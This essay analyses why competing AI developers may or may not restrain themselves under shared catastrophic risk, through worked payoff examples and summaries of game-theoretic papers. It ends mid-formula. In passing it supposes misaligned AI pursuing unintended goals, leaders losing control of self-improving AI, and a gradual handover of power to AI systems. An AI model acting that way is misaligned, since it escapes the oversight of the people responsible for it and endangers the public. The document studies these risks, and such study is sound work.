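# Self-interest and shared catastrophic risk among competing AI developers

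## What it means for a developer to internalise a shared risk

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and several hope to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In 2023, the chief executives of all three companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

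A developer that takes a shared catastrophic risk gets the profit if all goes well, but if it goes badly, the developer, its rivals and the public all bear the loss, whichever developer caused it. Economists, game theorists and philosophers disagree about whether competing developers can come to internalise this risk, which means counting the loss as their own before they act.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets it much lower, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if companies and governments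 carried on as usual. These are averaged opinions, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. The experts rated users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, yet gave those developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention.

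### The factory and its smoke

An external cost is the part of an action's cost that falls on people other than the one who acts. Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) opens with the standard example, a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours. Suppose the factory earns its owner 100 a day and the smoke does 130 of damage a day to washing, paintwork and lungs. The town as a whole is 30 worse off each day the factory runs, but the owner keeps running it because the damage falls on other people.

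Internalising the cost means making it count in the owner's decision. A court can do this by making the owner pay for the damage. A government can do it with a tax that rises with the damage. *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* reports that economists expected the owner to keep pursuing profit under such a tax, but the profitable choice would now also be the one that suits the town.

Coase thought this account was incomplete because sparing the neighbours harms the factory. He argued that the question is which of the two harms to allow. Likewise, when an AI developer slows down, the people who would have used its next model lose something. Internalising a risk therefore means weighing the whole loss against the gain, which doesn't require reducing the risk to zero.

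Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies while all three worked at OpenAI. They compare AI failures with faulty car brakes, citing a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens. Bad brakes can kill a pedestrian, who never bought the car and so cannot take their business elsewhere. An AI disaster could harm far more people who never dealt with the company. The harm may also be too diffuse to pin on one firm, or too large for the firm or any insurer to cover, and some of it may fall on future generations, who cannot sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that private firms have less reason to spend on safety when harms come late or are hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts catastrophic risk among AI's external costs, along with public fear and society's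 response to it, which arise even if the catastrophe never happens.

A factory's owner can live upwind of its smoke, but a developer's executives could not escape a large enough catastrophe. Most of the argument about self-interest depends on this difference. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that harm to the company itself is not an external cost, though the company may still give it too little weight. The total loss is split among the developer, its rivals and everyone else, who bear by far the largest share. Clearer thinking about its own interest might lead a developer to count its own share, but it is much less obvious how that would lead it to count the rest. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) quantifies this gap with a model of two rivals. In the model, a player that counts its own ruin in full still deploys too early, because the two players'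 combined loss is twice its own.

### Four meanings of "reframing self-interest"

The usual account equates a firm's interest with its profit over the next few years. Reframed self-interest also includes losses, later years or partners that this account leaves out, so people who recommend reframing can mean quite different things.

In one sense, internalising a shared risk means that the firm should count its own stake in a catastrophe. This stake is whatever the firm and its decision-makers would lose besides profit, such as the executives' lives and families, or the society in which they expected to enjoy their wealth.

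Internalising a shared risk can also mean that the firm looks further ahead. Askell and colleagues argue that a company which expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to take safety seriously now. In a game-theoretic version, rivals meet repeatedly with no known last round, and each holds back today because the other could retaliate tomorrow. The difficulty, according to Abraham and colleagues, is that AGI arrives once and ends the game. In their model, patience reliably sustains restraint only if each round is very likely to lead to another and joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint racing.

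Reasoning as a group is a larger step. The firm works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and does its part, instead of choosing what is best for itself given what the others will do.

"Reframing" sometimes also means changing the payoffs by agreement or law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, in the expectation that insurers would then require minimum safety measures. Tan considers legal liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and prize-sharing, which reduces the value of winning.

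A firm that counts its own stake, looks further ahead or reasons as part of a group changes what it considers in its decisions, but its payoffs stay the same. A good argument might be enough to bring about this change, but a new chief executive or a bad quarter could undo it. An agreement or a law changes the firm's payoffs. This requires someone with the power to write and enforce the terms, but it also works on executives whom arguments have not persuaded.

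### Two firms and one prize

A small example shows how much each of these can do. Its numbers are pure invention, and only the pattern matters.

Two firms compete for a prize of 100. Each can race, which means developing at full speed, or hold, which means slowing down for safety. If they act alike they split the prize 50/50. If only one races, it takes 90 and the other gets 10. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both hold, 10% if one races and 14% if both race. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each firm its own stake, C, measured on the same scale as the profit. A firm's expected payoff is then

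(1 − risk) × its share − risk × C.

For instance, if both firms hold and C is 600, each gets 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 600 = 49 − 12 = 37. The other payoffs follow the same way.

| One firm's payoff when | C = 0 | C = 600 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold | 49 | 37 | 29 |
| it races alone | 81 | 21 | −19 |
| it holds alone | 9 | −51 | −91 |
| both race | 43 | −41 | −97 |

With C at zero, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 81 rather than 49 if the rival holds, and 43 rather than 9 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 43 each, although each would get 49 if both held.

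With C at 600, a firm does better to hold if its rival holds (37 against 21) and to race if its rival races (−41 against −51). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The outcomes where both firms hold and where both race are stable. Both firms prefer the one where both hold, but neither wants to hold alone. With C at 1,000, a firm does better to hold whatever its rival does.

The value of C above which holding is the better choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds, racing raises the firm's expected profit from 49 to 81, a gain of 32, but also raises the risk from 2% to 10%, which adds an expected loss of 0.08 × C. Holding is better once that loss exceeds 32, which means a C above 400. If the rival races, joining in raises expected profit from 9 to 43, a gain of 34, and adds only four percentage points of risk. Holding is then better only if 0.04 × C exceeds 34, which means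 a C above 850. The second threshold is higher mainly because the rival has already created most of the risk.

Between 400 and 850 everything depends on what each firm expects of the other. At C = 600 holding is worth 16 more than racing against a rival that holds, and 10 less against a rival that races. It is the better bet if the firm puts the chance that its rival holds above 10 in 26, or about 38%. At C = 450 the firm would need to be 80% confident, and at C = 800 about 6% would do. (Trust of this kind is one of five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues identify.)

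Even the lower threshold is four times the entire prize, and a company can lose no more money than it has. Most of a C that large would therefore have to be non-financial losses, such as the lives of the people making the decision. How heavily executives weigh those losses is an empirical question. A firm that counts its own stake in full may also still race. At C = 300, each firm would do so, although the two together stand to lose 600.

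Published models also switch from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, or stag hunt, as the expected shared harm grows. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If x is the chance that a slower country still beats an accelerating one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses the switch as a probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

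In both models, unless catastrophe is certain, making it larger does not make holding the better reply to a rival that races, because both assume the danger is the same whether one side races or two. If the worked example made the same assumption, with a 10% risk whether one or both race, joint racing would yield 45 − 0.10 × C and holding alone 9 − 0.10 × C. Racing would then be better by 36 whatever the value of C. Tan goes further and argues that once a race is under way, the shared loss cancels out of the decision to deploy altogether, so a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Much of the game theory therefore depends on a question about technology, namely whether a second racer adds to the danger.

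Looking further ahead can restrain a firm or spur it on, depending on who it expects to receive the later income. Suppose each firm expects another 300 in later years, whoever wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe. A firm would lose that 300 in a catastrophe, just as it would lose C, so a C of just over 100 now has the same effect as a C of just over 400 did before. Suppose instead that the later income goes only to the winner, which raises the prize from 100 to 400. Both thresholds then quadruple, to 1,600 and 3,400.

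Two firms that reason as a group will both hold even if C is zero, because together they get 98 if both hold, 90 if one races and 86 if both race. But a firm that reasons this way against one that does not ends up with only 9.

Changing the payoffs also works when C = 0. A penalty of more than 34 for racing makes holding the better choice whatever the rival does, and so does a contract under which a lone racer keeps 52 of the prize and hands over 48. Liability that is due only after a catastrophe instead adds to C, up to the amount the firm can pay.

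Real developers differ from one another, do not know the odds, and make repeated choices. Askell and colleagues note, when discussing their own simple model, that restraint comes in degrees and that a company may cut back on safety without deciding to.

### The means and the positions

Some proposals for restraint rely on a coalition, a group in which each developer restrains itself on condition that the others do. At C = 600 such a group needs little more than mutual confidence, but at C = 0 either of the two firms gains 32 by leaving. A commitment is a stated promise about future conduct, with or without a penalty for breaking it. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A standard is a common safety requirement that others can use to check whether a developer is holding.

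A just order consists of fair terms of living together that the parties accept as binding even when they would gain by breaking them, together with the public institutions that uphold them. Its opposite is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes that worthwhile.

Writers take five positions on what could lead developers to show restraint. Some maintain that restraint already serves each developer's interest, once it counts everything it stands to lose. Others answer that each developer still does best to race, since a rival that races can cause the catastrophe anyway, or gain the advantage if there is none. A third group thinks agreements can make restraint worthwhile if they have the right terms and some way to check compliance. A fourth makes the narrower claim that joint restraint serves the leading firms, which could slow down together and keep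 their lead. A fifth objects to all of these views, holding that self-interest restrains firms only where they already accept a just order. They argue that firms with no sense of justice will break a bargain when it suits them, and that an unfair bargain can leave out the people who bear most of the risk.

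## The view that restraint already serves each developer's interest

The first of the five positions relies least on developers' good character. Its holders think that even a purely selfish developer should slow down, and that developers who hurry have misjudged their own interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. Chess champions may play ferociously, but if every prize is for checkers, they would do better to play checkers. Likewise, many groups are building AI as fast as they can, but this doesn't establish that speed is their best selfish move.

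Grace pictures several cities, each trying to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies haul in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the neighbours' hauling is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse. Grace thinks it matters whether speed benefits a developer, because people cite the need to win when they impose high risks on others and when they give up on coordinating with rivals. Both justifications fail if speed doesn't benefit the developer.

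She claims only that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish developer. To conclude that slowing down is better, one also has to estimate how likely the AI is to be dangerous, how much damage it would do, and what a developer loses if it holds back and a competitor's AI turns out to be valuable.

### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models these questions as a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. The states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human thinking in almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or to pause for safety.

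A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states C, which works like the own stake in the two-firm example but in multiples of a safe win. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If the winner paused, it is zero. A state's expected payoff is then

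P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C],

where s is the chance that its own win would be safe and r the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 after a pause and 0.85 after racing.

The odds of winning depend on the capability gap, on who races, and on a term for uncertainty, σ. With equally capable states and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance if they act alike, while a lone racer has 82% and a lone pauser 18%. With W = 1, the formula gives these payoffs:

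| One state's payoff when | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| it races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| it pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3 it is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At C = 10 each state does better to pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. A joint pause is stable when C is above about 1.6, and a state would pause even against a rival that races when C is above about 8.9. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7. More uncertainty also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 2.2 at σ = 0.2, because racing then improves a state's odds by less.

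Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner does best to pause, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best to race, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

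Pausing alone can benefit a state here only because the model assumes that a state that "pauses" can still win, and that its win is perfectly safe. The cautious state sometimes wins the race and so prevents the catastrophe. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the risk from a racing rival would be 15% either way, and C would cancel out, as it does in the models described earlier where a second racer adds no danger. The model therefore supports joint restraint far better than it supports stopping alone.

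Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but argue that it is growing because states act on the harm they perceive, and perceived harm is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, adds that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

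Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It also measures only concern, while the model depends on concern relative to the prize, which may have grown too. Official policy has not moved in one direction either. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* describes a 2026 meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government pressed other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

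### Higher risks, smaller gains and other options

Roussel and colleagues leave the size of C open. One of them, Leonard Dung, had already tried to assess the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, written with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private gains and neglect the alternatives.

Of the risks from AI, advocates of racing mostly worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they expect technical research to solve the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four dangers that would remain even if it were solved. Whoever controls AGI could misuse it. A state about to lose the race could start a war to avoid losing. Rapid disruptions could add up until society breaks down, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. They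 also argue that AI able to locate submarines and missiles would make a nuclear first strike more feasible and might put nuclear powers on hair-trigger alert.

Racing would also weaken the technical research. A test that finds a dangerous capability is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

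The private gain that is supposed to justify racing is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough. Dominance might require being many steps ahead, and rivals can close a gap by stealing a model, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging data centres. A sudden acceleration, with AI improving AI, could open a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

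The neglected alternatives are cooperation, backed by inspections and sanctions, and deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend cooperation and remain undecided about deterrence, which could escalate into war.

They follow the argument through a series of payoff tables, in which only the ranking of the numbers matters. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. The higher risks lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, but the dilemma remains because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. The smaller gains lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which ties it with joint restraint. Only the benefits of cooperation, which raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, produce an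 assurance game. The conclusion therefore depends most on cooperation, and they leave its likelihood outside the scope of their paper.

Racing is still the better response to a racing rival in all of these tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing in a race can start one. In July 2025, they denied that an AGI race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems. It is harder to deny that companies are racing. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two firms of racing recklessly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

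### From states to firms

Both papers are mainly about states, and some of their premises apply to firms better than others. The argument about research time applies best, since developers run many of the tests and decide how soon the next model follows. The claim that racing provokes racing also seems to hold for firms that watch each other's releases.

The doubts about world domination matter less, because a lead of a few months may be enough for a firm to win contracts and attract investors. Fast imitation makes such a lead less valuable, but it also gives the firm less time to earn back what it spent, which is a reason to hurry on to the next model.

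A state that falls behind still has its territory, tax revenue and army, but a firm can go bankrupt, and its investors may withdraw or push out a cautious chief executive long before that. This pressure is strong at a company such as Anthropic, which was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. In the model, W is close to 1 for the firm as an organisation.

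W may be much smaller for the people who run a company than for the company itself. Executives of a beaten company keep their savings and can go to work for the winner, so they lose less than they would by living in a country that a rival dominates. Self-interest therefore gives an executive a stronger reason for restraint than it gives the company. But an executive who acts on that reason may be replaced by someone who doesn't.

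Firms also have fewer alternatives to racing than states do. They cannot sign treaties, impose sanctions or inspect a competitor's data centre without its consent, although they can ask a government to bind everyone. There are also more than two firms, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational. They also warn that politicians who face elections may act against their country's long-term interest. Executives who need to close a funding round face a similar problem.

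### Who loses in a catastrophe

Everything so far assumes that a catastrophe harms whoever causes it. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven contrasts a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, with an uncontrolled superintelligence, which also threatens its maker. Human extinction would by definition include the developer who caused it.

This view is weaker for smaller catastrophes. A million deaths, the threshold in the expert survey described earlier, is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Almost every AI executive would survive an event of that size, and some of their companies might too. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions cyberattacks that take down power grids or financial systems. Such attacks would hurt a developer mostly through its customers, its reputation and the courts. The timing or the victims also differ in some of the cases that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum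 list. Someone who uses AGI to seize power gains from doing so, and if people hand over control to AI gradually, the worst may come after today's executives have retired.

Wealth may also buy some protection from disaster, or the feeling of it. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, quotes a 2016 profile in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed his preparations for disaster, including guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. None of this would help against a superintelligence that was killing everyone, but it might help in a pandemic. Self-interest therefore gives developers a strong reason for restraint when the risk is extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but a much weaker one when a disaster would mainly kill other people.

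### If developers think the risk is small

Executives might accept all of this and still race because they consider a catastrophe unlikely. Smith reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, though Altman later called it "big enough to take seriously". If racing in the model carried a 2% risk instead of 15% but improved a state's odds just as much, C would have to exceed about 18, rather than 1.6, for a joint pause to be stable.

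The best reply is that many of the people involved do not think the risk is small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Hindustan Times reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that concern generally rises with seniority, according to TechCentral.ie. These statements come mostly from one unusually worried company, and they concern the total risk. A selfish developer needs to know how much its own slowdown would reduce that risk, and few executives have published an estimate.

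Smith raises a motive that could outweigh even a high estimated risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI either to kill him or to make him immortal may accept a big gamble because he will otherwise die of old age. But this is a better reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly. Suppose his chance of dying each year is 0.3%. Waiting five years lowers his chance of living to see AI by about 1.5 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than that. For an older person with a 2% yearly risk of death, the reduction would have to be nearly ten points.

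### If developers already carry the risk

A commenter on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argued in 2025 that developers' interests need no reframing, because extinction would take the lives and money of an AI company's founders, staff and investors. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would also spread far beyond the winning firm. On this view, each firm already weighs roughly the same risks and benefits as society does. If firms still choose to go fast, the commenter argued, the reason is a disagreement about facts and forecasts rather than a failure to cooperate.

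The commenter relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner acting for society weighs faster growth against the danger of extinction to decide when to stop. Because the planner has no competitors, the model cannot settle whether rivalry makes developers take too much risk.

Even a developer with no rivals could take too much risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that success is worth 1 to every person and extinction costs every person 10. Each person should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the developer's chief executive also gets wealth and fame worth 4 from success, he gains 5 in total and would accept a risk of up to 5 in 15, or about 33%. He would accept far more risk than everyone else would want, even though he counts his own death in full. Rivalry adds the problem from the two-firm example, where neither firm counts what the other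 stands to lose.

Disagreement about the odds of catastrophe explains part of what developers do, but it doesn't make the result safe. When several developers each judge the danger for themselves, the most optimistic one has the least reason to wait, and the others have to respond to its pace.

What firms ask of governments also gives some reason to doubt the claim. If each firm were content with its own trade-off, none would have much reason to seek limits on all of them. Yet by September 2026, TechCentral.ie reports, Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases together, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. According to Mint, Anthropic has also argued that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Public appeals are easy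 to make, and the large AI companies have mostly sought lighter regulation or a hand in writing it. Still, the appeals are more consistent with a firm that feels its rivals keep it from slowing down than with one that is happy with its speed.

### If developers value what others fear

Some people in the industry may not regard human extinction as a loss. Dan Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) focuses mainly on total utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans, and exist in far greater numbers, this theory could favour giving them the resources that humans need to live. Hendrycks also discusses accelerationists, who value greater intelligence and complexity for their own sake and see AI as humanity's rightful heir.

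Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians he names want humans to die out. He worries that they might accept a higher risk of it for an enormous prize. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, such a person would have a much lower C, because C measures the loss relative to the value of winning.

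Others have described the same attitude. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, who runs the AI risk nonprofit Evitable, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers build AI because somebody else will if they don't, because they want money and, in some cases, because they want AI to replace humanity. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's view that few people believe this, but that those who do hold influential positions. Landymore's best-known example, the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, does not run a leading AI company.

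Participants in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* gave Hendrycks two replies. The first is that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in charge, since AI systems may feel nothing or may suffer. The second is that a utilitarian who wants AI successors still needs them to flourish. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, with no particular regard for anyone's wellbeing, so even this utilitarian has reason to slow down until researchers know how to control the outcome. Another participant answered that a misaligned AI might still be good at securing its own wellbeing, but nobody could count on that.

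Neither reply applies to accelerationists who would welcome any sufficiently intelligent successor. For them C may be zero or even negative, so fear of extinction gives them no reason to hold back. Little evidence indicates that such people set policy at the leading firms. The chief executives of those firms signed the 2023 extinction statement, which suggests that they, at least, count extinction as a loss.

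## The view that each developer still does best to race

An AI executive can fear extinction and still push to build the next model as fast as possible. Several game theorists think this can be rational, because a firm that slows down alone loses its place in the race while most of the danger remains. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who doubt that they can safely slow down on their own, so they ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has internalised the stakes, but a firm could agree with him and still see no benefit in stopping alone.

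### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but skimping on safety does when µ is small.

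The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm gets zero in a disaster, so the model assumes that a disaster hits all firms equally.

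Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. The cost is that its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

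s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to be the winner whose precautions count, so it has less reason to take any.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Each team knows the capability of | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0% | 60% |
| only itself | 33% | 67% |
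| everyone | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to make up for it. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader skimps if the runner-up is close behind.

Both results have exceptions. At low e and low µ, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own. Adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

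### Joining a race that everyone expects to lose from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The firms also believe that being first is enormously valuable.

The main result is that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. AGI is then more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

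A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The two-firm example contains a case like this. When a firm's own stake is 600, it gets −41 if both firms race and −51 if it holds while its rival races. Leaving the industry would be worse still, at −60, because the firm would have no share of the prize and would still face its rival's 10% risk. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush to deploy despite an expected loss. In Tan's model, the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the shared loss cancels out of each firm's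 decision.

UChicago Harris suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on development, and why they ask for regulation. A firm may want common rules for selfish reasons, because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. In the two-firm example with no own stake at all, a binding rule that both must hold raises each firm's payoff from 43 to 49. Even a firm that cared about nothing except profit would support such a rule, though it would also break the rule if nobody was checking. (Critics suspect that the leading firms are really after market power, which is a different selfish reason.)

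The policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine work by changing how firms divide their resources, and each helps only in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation** leaves fewer firms, so each has less need to hurry.
- **Limits on resources**, such as computing power, always delay AGI, but they can make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, extra resources allow them to spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit can backfire. Above the critical market size, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous and a limit helps. Dziuda favours restricting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.
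- **Commitment devices** allow a firm to bind itself to a slower and safer course. If its competitors believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
- **A cautious public project**, run by a government that puts safety before speed, offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

The commitment result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that the model shows restraint is futile. A firm may gain from slowing down if it can convince its rivals that it is committed to doing so, though it has little reason to slow down otherwise.

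### More rivals and a weaker fear

In the worked example, a firm facing one racing rival held back only if its own stake exceeded the gain from racing divided by the risk it added, or 34 ÷ 0.04 = 850. Now suppose there are ten firms and the other nine are racing. If the tenth also races, it adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk and expects a net gain of 10, after allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out its profit. It holds back only if its own stake exceeds 10 ÷ 0.005 = 2,000.

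The more rivals a firm has, the less its fear of its own losses deters it from racing. A firm with a stake of 1,000 held back against a single rival, whatever that rival did, but it would join this race of ten. Racing adds 5 to its own expected loss, which is less than the 10 it gains. If all ten firms have the same stake, one firm's decision to race adds 50 to the group's expected loss, not counting losses to the public.

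This depends on the added risk shrinking faster than the gain. From the two-firm race to the ten-firm race, the added risk fell to an eighth, while the gain fell only to a little under a third. If the gain had also fallen to an eighth, the threshold would have stayed at 850.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a contest in which extra rivals do make everyone more careful. It begins with the American and German atomic bomb projects. Physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the end of mankind. He later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million.

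In Polborn's model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its odds of winning, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. A more cautious player gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions. A player who loosens its restrictions further than the others adds the same risk however many rivals there are, but with more rivals, doing so is less likely to win the contest. A contest between two rivals is therefore the most dangerous, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

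In one numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. If an advantage in strength matters moderately, the risk of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is about 7% with two players and 3% with ten. If it matters ten times as much, the risk is 42% with two players and 21% with ten. Competition can therefore be very dangerous even among players who care far more about survival than about winning. Polborn's comparison also holds fixed the most reckless player's willingness to take risks, but in a real industry, any newcomer might be more reckless than every existing firm.

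### Fear of catastrophe and the pull of the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a lab to go too fast. The first is that the lab counts only part of the danger its speed creates. The second is that speed takes the prize from a competitor, which helps the lab but not the industry.

Gan asks how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. For N competing labs, the hurdle is

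N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

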